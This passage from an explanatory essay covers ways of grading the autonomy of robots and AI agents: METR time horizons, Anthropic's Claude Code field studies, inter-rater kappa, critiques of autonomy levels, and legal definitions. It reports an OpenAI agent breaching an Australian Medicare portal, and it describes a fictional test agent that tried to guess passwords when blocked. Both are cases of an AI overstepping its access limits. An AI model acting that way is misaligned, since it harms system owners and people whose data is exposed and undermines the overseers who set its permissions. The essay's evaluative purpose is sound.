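Each row also needs to be tested with several wordings of the request. An agent that responds correctly to 90% of wordings has a 90% chance of passing a row tested with one wording, but a 59% chance of getting all five right if the grader tests five.

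A car's microphones pick up a siren automatically, but a coding agent gets most of its text by opening files or running commands. If it never opens the project's rules, it won't see the ban on new libraries. The inventory should therefore cover everything the agent could have looked up, and a failure to look should count as a failure to respond.

### What the controlling code shows

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents by reading the code that controls them, without running them. They scored five attributes of agents built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for language-model agents. The attributes fall into two categories, impact and oversight. Impact covers what the agent can do and where, and oversight covers how people direct and monitor it.

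| Category | Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Prepared tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Internet and host machine both open |
| Oversight | Orchestration, the order in which agents work | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limited number of rounds | No limit |
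| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring depends on a few settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be always, terminate or never. Three researchers agreed on scores for ten AutoGen applications. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions because they can run arbitrary code, and seven got it for the human in the loop. None got it for observability because all ten kept some kind of log. GraphRAG_Ollama, an application for reasoning over data, got the lowest score on three of the five attributes.

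The researchers agreed well on some attributes and poorly on others. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.64 overall. It was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that don't appear in the standard settings.

Reading the code costs little and can't cause an accident, and one reviewer could get through many applications. It works well for filling in the template's rows for the system, its permissions and the human input it allows, but it doesn't show whether the agent does anything well. For example, an application that can run any code gets the highest mark for actions even if every program it writes crashes. The marks for observability have the same fault as the top steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since an agent is graded as more autonomous if its developer deletes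 the logs.

Even the setting for human input is hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues point out that one agent in an application may consult the user while directing many others that never do. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

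### METR's time horizon

Finding out whether an agent can do the work requires running it. The best-known test result for agents is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon.

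To measure it, METR first times people on a set of software tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, T is the 50% horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If T is 4 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour.

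In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon reached four hours in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but Todd extrapolated that figure from an index of general capability.

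These figures have wide margins of error. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Even with the larger set, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. The set has few very long tasks, and when an agent completes nearly all of them, the results do little to constrain the curve's position.

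The human times are also uncertain, so ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

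A tenfold increase in time horizon also isn't always the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 26 models' results on the 228 tasks to convert human time into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, let alone twice as autonomous.

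In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

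### Long tasks and varied conditions

Like a wider range of conditions, a longer task gives more chances for something to go wrong. But an agent might spend an eight-hour task in a single tidy project, using one language and three tools. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks behind the original trend were software engineering or research, although AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

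A single time horizon averages over kinds of task on which an agent's success rate can differ widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a separate breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves finished models to users.

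The grader should treat length as one factor among several. The grader tested the fictional agent on 40 bugs for each cell of this table and passed a cell only if the agent fixed at least 37 without help. With 37 successes, the grader can be 95% confident that the agent's true success rate is above 80%.

| Code base | Under 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with good tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
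| Large, with good tests | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Large, with no tests | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Written in a rare language | Fail | Fail | Untested |

The agent passes 6 cells and fails 5, and 1 is untested. If an update let it finish week-long tasks in small projects with good tests, its time horizon might become several times longer, but the table would stay the same. An update that let it handle short tasks in a rare language would add one passed cell but barely change the time horizon.

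The three tested cells in the right-hand column each need 40 tasks of more than four hours, so timing one person on each task takes at least 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. The table covers only one set of permissions and tools, so an agent that may only propose changes, or that has no web browser, needs a separate table.

Agents also perform worse in ordinary work than in tests. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap between these figures and METR's four hours comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Lowering the success threshold from 80% to 50% also increases the task length for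 OpenAI's agents roughly tenfold, since they succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

### What people do while the agent works

Field data show how people use an agent outside tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. To measure how long Claude worked without interruption, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

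The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has since fallen somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users giving the agent more to do.

The length of a turn is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic sells a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes. Turn length doesn't measure neglect tolerance either, because most turns don't end in a loss of performance. A 45-second turn may have ended because the agent completed a small task well.

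METR's time horizon can't be used to check the 45-minute figure either, because the five hours it gives for Opus 4.5 is how long a person would need for the task, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. The two trends are consistent because a user who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt.

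The grader should list the approvals that an agent's settings require separately from the interventions that its task needs. Suppose an agent runs for 100 turns of ten actions each. A new user who approves every action gives 1,000 approvals and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user who approves everything in advance interrupts 9 times. If the log records only interruptions, the agent looks nearly twice as dependent on the experienced user. If it also records approvals, which the settings required whether or not the task did, the agent looks over a hundred times as dependent on the new user.

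Interruptions need sorting by cause too. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which looks like help Claude needed. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements, in effect setting a new goal. If the 32% held for experienced users, they would be interrupting to give needed help in about 3% of turns. However, Claude did the sorting, and privacy rules kept people from checking most of it by hand.

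An agent's stops also count as human input if a person has to answer. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and 11% were requests for approval. A user could have prevented many of those stops by changing the permissions, without making the agent more capable.

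Anthropic also had Claude score the autonomy of nearly a million individual tool calls from 1 to 10, based on how independently the agent seemed to be working. As with the washing machine, the simpler job scored higher, with sending automatic meeting reminders averaging 7.6 and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaging 4.8.

The user's skill affects all these numbers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt set off about five actions for novices and twelve for experts. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. The study compared sessions of similar kind and value, though experts may still have chosen different tasks. A grader should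 record the user's expertise as an operating condition and hold it fixed when comparing agents.

### Levels that follow the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, avoids most of this measurement by grading the user's role instead. Its five levels are, in order, operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale is useful to product designers because it makes them decide when the agent should turn to a person and what for.

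The chart fits actual sessions less neatly. From October to April, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. The same user is therefore close to an operator for planning and an observer for execution. A user can also move an agent several levels up the chart by turning off approvals, even though this changes neither the inputs the agent responds to nor the conditions it can work in.

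### Places the agent was never meant to go

An agent with a web browser can reach any machine connected to the internet, not just those in a mapped service area. Its operating conditions are limited only by the permissions people set and by how the agent behaves when it meets them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending breached an Australian government Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026; Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

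To test what the agent does when something blocks its way, the grader can build a copy of a website in a closed network and put the information the task needs behind a login. A table of code bases and task lengths would not include such a login as a condition. In 40 runs of this test, the fictional agent stopped and reported the problem 37 times and tried to guess a password 3 times.

That is a success rate of 93%, which would pass a cell for fixing bugs. The inventory marks the row as a fail because the company set a stricter threshold for this one event. The stricter threshold is right because an agent that met 1,000 locked doors a day would try to force about 75 of them.

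### The completed profile

The grader measured human input using the 240 runs in the six cells that the agent passed. An experienced developer supervised these runs. Reviewers judged that 10 of the developer's interventions were needed and 3 were unclear, and they found 2 failures that the developer had missed. If each of these cases occurred in a separate run, the agent needed help in 12 to 15 runs.

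The right-hand column of the profile shows how much of it Anthropic's two field studies could fill in for Claude Code.

| Measurement | Fictional agent | Claude Code in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Correct response to 5 of 8 events, false response to 1 of 2 lookalikes | No figure |
| Conditions | 6 cells passed, 5 failed, 1 untested | No figure by cell; success with firm evidence in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of more skilled users' |
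| Human input | Needed in 5% to 6% of runs in the passed cells | Interruptions in 5% to 9% of turns; people made 70% of planning and 20% of execution decisions |
| Longest uninterrupted work | Not recorded, because runs had a cost limit | Over 45 minutes in 0.1% of turns at the January peak |
| Behaviour when denied access | Tried to get round it in 3 of 40 runs | No figure |
| What the figures cover | One version, one set of tools and permissions | Several versions, October 2025 to April 2026 |

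Given this profile, the company could let the fictional agent make bug fixes of any length in small projects with good tests, and short ones in its large projects. It should keep the agent off the open internet until an updated version passes the row on denied access. This would also cut off the web pages the agent uses to look up libraries, so the grader would have to run the table again without them.

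## Checking a grade before relying on it

The profile of the bug-fixing agent depends on many judgements, such as which of the developer's interventions the agent needed. A second assessor should repeat some of those judgements before the company gives the agent access to its code. If the two assessors' results differ, the profile reflects the assessor's judgement as well as the agent's autonomy.

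### Whether two assessors agree

The two assessors grade the same machines separately, without seeing each other's grades. The share of machines that get the same grade from both is the observed agreement, p_o. Some of that agreement is luck, because even assessors who handed out grades at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

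κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same is true of Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more assessors.

Suppose two assessors sort 100 delivery robots into low, medium and high autonomy.

| First assessor | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high | Total |
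|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 13 | 2 | 60 |
| Medium | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| High | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 12 + 13 = 70 robots, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would say "low" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, "medium" with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and "high" with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. These add up to a p_e of 0.40, so

κ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

Landis and Koch proposed the commonly used labels in 1977, calling kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They described the divisions as arbitrary, so a grader should look at what the disagreement would do in practice. If a city required extra tests for every "high" robot, each assessor would send 20 robots for testing, but only 13 robots would be on both lists.

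In 13 of the 30 disagreements in the table, the first assessor said "low" and the second said "medium", while the reverse happened only 3 times. The assessors probably draw the line between those two grades in different places, and a clearer description of it might remove much of the disagreement.

Unweighted kappa counts a mismatch between low and high the same as one between low and medium. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for grades that are close. With half credit for neighbouring grades, observed agreement rises to 0.83, chance agreement rises to 0.59, and kappa becomes 0.59. But half credit assumes that the steps between grades are equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish.

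Small samples make kappa very uncertain. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.65 with 100 robots, but from about 0.03 to 0.97 with 10. The kappas that Cihon and colleagues calculated for agents' code come from only ten applications, so the differences between attributes may be partly chance. But agreement on observability, for example, was only 0.47, plausibly because the three researchers found it hard to separate logs that help developers from information that a user could act on.

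Assessors can agree on a wrong grade. Two assessors who both copy the maker's brochure will give the same grade, and any two readers of Molina's five-step chart could agree that a washing machine belongs at the top. A low kappa can be a sign that a scale is vague, but kappa can't show whether the scale measures the right thing.

To check a profile, the assessors should compare the judgements behind it: which response each event requires, whether a trip failed, and whether the machine needed a given takeover. Measuring agreement on each judgement shows which part of the method needs work.

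### Whether a scale fits real machines

Clothier, Williams and Perez tested whether published scales could classify real aircraft, in a paper on the concept of autonomy in safety rules for civil drones published in the proceedings of the Australian Computer Society's *Australian System Safety Conference* (2014). Gyagenda and Roth report that the test applied ten frameworks, including the one by Huang and colleagues, to six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one of those did so unambiguously. Even that one could not distinguish between aircraft that fly unsupervised, aircraft that fly under supervision and aircraft that a person flies remotely.

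Some scales have no step for a particular machine, and others have two steps that fit it equally well. Merging steps fixes both problems but loses distinctions. If a scale's only step were "aircraft", all assessors would agree on where to place all six machines, but nobody would learn anything from the grades. A useful test of a scale therefore includes a few pairs of machines that clearly differ, to check that the scale gives them different grades.

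Six aircraft are too few to show how often each framework would fail in general use. A later and larger study, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), graded every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. Its scale runs from level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, to level 5, where the robot operates without human involvement. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, 86% of the robots are at level 1. Another 6% are at level 3, where the robot performs a whole task while a surgeon watches and can step in.

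Chance agreement is high because so many robots are at one level. Two assessors who assigned grades at random in these proportions would agree about 75% of the time. If two real assessors agreed on 90% of the robots, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6. An assessor who wrote "level 1" on every form would match the published grade 86% of the time, so a study of agreement needs extra machines from the rare levels.

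The levels also vary between publications. *Surgery 4.0*, published in August 2026, puts bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4. With both, a surgeon sets or approves the plan and the machine carries it out as a programmed sequence under supervision. In the thoracic review, a level 4 system completes whole procedures with minimal human intervention. Milling a cavity for an implant is one task within an operation, which fits that review's level 3 better. The two publications may cover different devices, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a hospital can't compare a "level 3" robot with a "level 4" one unless both grades come from the same scale.

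Neither number shows how the robot reacts while it cuts. If the bone shifts, one robot may stop while another finishes its programmed path. Both could be at the same level, since both follow an approved plan under supervision.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the International Electrotechnical Commission's 2017 technical guidance for medical equipment uses four functions to describe a device: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. If each function belongs either to the surgeon or to the machine, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. A six-level scale has to merge or omit some of them.

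### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to give up levels of autonomy altogether. The task force behind the report had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers.

One objection is that a machine is rarely at a single level. Here is a fictional reconnaissance drone during one flight:

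| Function | Take-off | Search | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Changing the route | Person | Computer proposes, person approves | Computer |
| Choosing what to photograph | Not needed | Person | Not needed |

During the search, the drone is near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for steering, in the middle for its route and at the bottom for its camera. On the way home, it is near the top for everything. The task force saw Sheridan's levels as a way to describe how a person and a computer are interacting at a given moment, but military planners had treated them as stages of development that every programme should pass through in order.

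The task force argued that planners who aim for the next level spend money on what the computer can do and neglect the displays that tell an operator what it is doing and whether it is still following the mission's priorities. It said the resulting machines work well in expected situations but fail in others, so the services have to add staff to cover the gaps. This is an informed judgement, based on what the task force's members saw in military programmes. But other causes could produce the same failures, including rushed wartime deployment, which the task force also blamed.

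The task force proposed examining each design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would record which decisions the computer makes for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how this changes between phases of a mission. They would also list the trade-offs. For example, software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer suits the situation.

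In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) dispute the assumption behind levels of autonomy, that autonomy is one quantity. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A system can have either one without the other.

| | Free to act by itself | Kept under control |
|---|---|---|
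| Able to manage | Works well if people can follow what it is doing | Under-reliance, as with early Mars rovers |
| Not able to manage | Over-trust | A burden on the people who have to run it |

NASA limited how much its early Mars rovers did by themselves because a mistake would have been so costly, and had a large team of engineers manage them. A robotaxi that drives into a flood has been given more freedom than it can handle. A single scale can't rank the two, because the robotaxi is ahead in freedom to act and the rover is ahead in coping with the conditions it is allowed to work in.

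Bradshaw and colleagues also describe autonomy as an idealised account of how the machine, the work and the situation interact, rather than a property of the machine alone. A thermostat works very well by itself in a house, but not as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They apply the same reasoning to people. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, but depends on the team for things no individual could do.

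Automation also changes the work that people do. When a household robot takes over a chore, its owner has to set its goals and monitor its progress, which takes different skills from doing the chore. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues criticise the beliefs that automation reduces the number of staff, the training they need and the errors they make. A buyer who expects a high autonomy level to reduce staffing could therefore be disappointed.

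### Why people go on grading

People still have to decide which robot to buy and which aircraft needs a stricter licence, and without a grade they decide on vaguer grounds. Regulators have tried doing without degrees of autonomy. *Trust and Safety* (2021) reported that Australia's aviation authority applied the requirements for remotely piloted aircraft to all uncrewed aircraft, whatever their level of autonomy, although releasing an autonomous one needed special approval. In *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, Nawaz (2024) criticises the European Union for treating drones as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. Nawaz argues that this makes safety rules worse, and would replace it with a spectrum.

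Many of the objections apply to levels but not to degrees. The Defense Science Board calls autonomy a continuum, from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision, but it rejects dividing that continuum into steps and giving a whole vehicle one step for a whole mission. The six-part template requires a grader to assess one function at a time, so the drone can get separate results for steering, route and camera.

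Stating the context removes another part of the problem. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper*, a panel on remotely piloted aircraft proposed describing automation by its system, task and context, though it still planned to develop a set of levels. The thermostat in Antarctica then causes no difficulty, because it passes the indoor cells and the grade covers nothing else. Recording ability and permission separately likewise deals with the Mars rovers, which would have a wide range of abilities and a narrow set of permissions.

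An autonomy profile counts human input only against a machine, even when that input may improve the result. Suppose search robot X asks its operator ten questions per shift, and together they find 18 of 20 dummies hidden in a ruined building. Robot Y asks nothing and finds 14. Y needs less human input, but a rescue service would rather have X, whose questions may be the reason the pair finds more. Anyone grading machines that work alongside people should therefore also report what the machine and the person achieve together, separately from the autonomy grade.

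### Safety and intelligence

A machine can get a high grade for autonomy without being intelligent. Gyagenda and Roth define intelligence as the ability to acquire or use knowledge, and point out that an ordinary deterministic program can also run a machine without help. A lift, for example, follows fixed rules to answer every call in a building without an attendant. A language model that solves hard physics problems but can't open a file is intelligent but would get a low grade for autonomy.

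Safety needs its own measurements because a failure rate counts all failures equally. Suppose delivery robot A fails on 200 of 10,000 trips, always by stopping on the pavement. Robot B fails on only 100, but 10 of those failures are collisions. If the required success rate is 98.5%, only B passes, despite its collisions.

Perez, Clothier and Williams proposed a measure more directly tied to safety in *Risk-management of UAS robust autonomy for integration into civil aviation safety frameworks*. An aircraft has "robust autonomy" if, when something abnormal happens, it can either continue or abort without falling below a minimum acceptable level of safety. A drone that lands in a clear field whenever the wind picks up would do well on this measure, but it would fail every windy cell on condition coverage because it wouldn't deliver its parcel. A buyer needs both results, since a safe drone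 may not do its job, and one that does its job on most days may be dangerous on the others.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, takes a similar position. It treats the autonomy levels as a frame of reference for regulators and engineers but recommends a scorecard that also covers technical performance, quality of movement, safety and clinical validity.

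A machine's grade does not measure how much people trust it. The University of Queensland treats autonomy as independent of users' beliefs and attitudes, and calls a system trusted when people are willing to rely on it. An advertising campaign can raise trust without changing any cell in the table, which is a reason to keep user surveys out of the grade.

### Who sets the goals

A machine with a high grade may still have no say over its purpose. Gyagenda and Roth include choosing goals in their definition of autonomy, but only intermediate ones. A robotaxi told to reach the airport may decide to change lanes or avoid a blocked street, but a passenger picked the destination. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a stricter view from Michael Luck and co-authors, who argued that generating one's own goals should be the defining characteristic of autonomy.

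The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) takes this view further in *Fully Autonomous AI*. Totschnig finds the engineers' sense of "autonomy" oddly weak because it covers only how independently a machine pursues a fixed goal. In philosophy, autonomy usually means choosing one's own goal or principle of action. A fully autonomous machine would therefore be able to change even its final goal, the one that its other goals serve.

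Many writers on the risks of AI think that a rational machine would never change its final goal. They argue that such a machine judges its options by how well they serve its present goal, and that adopting a different goal would usually serve the present one badly, because a machine is unlikely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Totschnig replies that this argument depends on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that a machine with general intelligence may well come to modify its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world.

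Suppose somebody tells a machine to keep a forest in its natural state, and the machine learns that people have burned, planted and grazed the forest for thousands of years. No period stands out as natural, so the goal no longer determines what to do, and the machine has to adopt a more definite goal or stop. A defender of the usual argument could answer that the machine is only interpreting its original goal, and that it could ask its owner what "natural" meant. Such cases show that a vague goal may not stay fixed, but it is less clear that they show a machine abandoning a goal it fully understood.

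Changing goals can't be enough for self-rule, because a fault that replaced a robot's instructions with random ones would change its goals without making it govern itself. This clearly fails Formosa's test for human autonomy, acting on authentic values, which Formosa keeps separate from machine autonomy. A robotaxi that learns to drive in snow becomes more autonomous as a machine but gets no closer to having values of its own. If Totschnig is right that the two senses are a weaker and a stronger version of one idea, the robotaxi is partway to full autonomy, but adding sensors and learning to drive in more kinds of weather would never take it the rest of the way.

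The dispute over goal-setting makes little difference to the measurements. People choose the final goals of delivery robots and bug-fixing agents, so ranking these machines by whether they set their own would give them all the same result. A grader can add a line to the profile saying who sets the final goal and how much freedom the machine has to choose intermediate ones. That freedom matters for safety even when nobody doubts who set the final goal, as with the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare portal, which had not chosen its own.

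### Who answers for the result

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomy could leave nobody responsible for a death. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. The more the machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, the less fair it is to blame them. The officer who sent the weapon did not choose its target. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, Sparrow argues, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

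Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't control everything they do, but not enough to bear full responsibility.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they don't choose the result. An officer who fires artillery near a village is responsible for the shells that miss. Sparrow rejects this comparison for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would then be held responsible for a decision the officer didn't make. Bradshaw and colleagues argue more simply that, for machines in general, only people are held responsible for consequences and only people decide how much authority to give a machine.

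The gap that Sparrow describes arises when nobody could have predicted or controlled the machine's choice, so a high grade on inputs and conditions does not by itself produce it. When coverage is high, testers have seen the machine do what its goal requires in many situations, which makes it more predictable in those situations. A robot that passes 900 cells may surprise its owner less than one that passes 10.

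The profile can help to place responsibility for a failure. A company that sends a robotaxi into a cell the car has failed knew about the danger, and one that sends it into an untested cell chose to take an unknown risk. Responsibility is hardest to place when the car fails in a cell it passed. A car that meets a 99% threshold can still fail on up to 1 trip in 100, and everyone who built and ran it may have acted reasonably. Whoever set the threshold accepted those failures in advance, so the grade should include the name of that person or body.

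The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) advises the British government that autonomous flight needs legal mechanisms for assigning civil and criminal liability when something goes wrong.

### What the law does with degrees

Legal definitions of autonomy often depend on a yes-or-no question. The Law Commission's aviation consultation (2024) used the existing British definition, under which an operation is autonomous if an uncrewed aircraft flies without a remote pilot being able to intervene. A simple drone that follows a fixed route with no radio link is therefore autonomous, while a drone that finds its own way around storms and other aircraft is not, as long as a pilot could take over.

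The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Cihon and colleagues note that the Act explains this as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Act provides no scale for measuring either.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition set a low threshold for autonomy, excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in the data is autonomous enough if it then generates a recommendation that nobody specified exactly. It must still meet the rest of the definition, including the requirement that it infers how to generate its outputs, so a thermostat that follows one fixed rule isn't an AI system even if it runs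 unattended.

Once a system has passed the test, a higher degree of autonomy doesn't move it into a stricter legal class. The Act's heavier duties depend mainly on what people use the system for, such as hiring staff or deciding who gets credit. The Commission advises makers to consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight and other safeguards. A profile would help with this because it shows the conditions in which a person is most likely to have to step in.

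The United States defines autonomy in weapons by one function. Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

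Under the directive, a weapon's category determines how much review it needs. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quoted the Defense Science Board as saying that the 2012 version, then in force, required a much more rigorous review and approval process before anyone could develop lethal autonomous weapons, but did not prohibit them.

The three definitions can lead to different answers for the same machine, such as an armed drone that selects and attacks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The AI Act and the civil drone rules exclude military use, but their wording can still be compared with the directive's.

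| Definition | What it asks | Result for the supervised drone |
|---|---|---|
| British drone rules | Is the remote pilot unable to intervene? | Not autonomous |
| EU AI Act | Does it have some independence from people? | Meets the autonomy part of the definition |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Can it select and engage targets without further intervention? | Autonomous |

A high degree of autonomy also doesn't determine whether a system counts as autonomous under the directive. A munition that circles over an area and attacks any radar of one particular type is autonomous under the directive, even if it responds to almost nothing else. An armed drone that navigates through storms, avoids missiles and tracks vehicles by itself is semi-autonomous if an operator has to select each target. The drone would still get a much higher grade than the munition for the inputs it responds to and the conditions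 it can work in.
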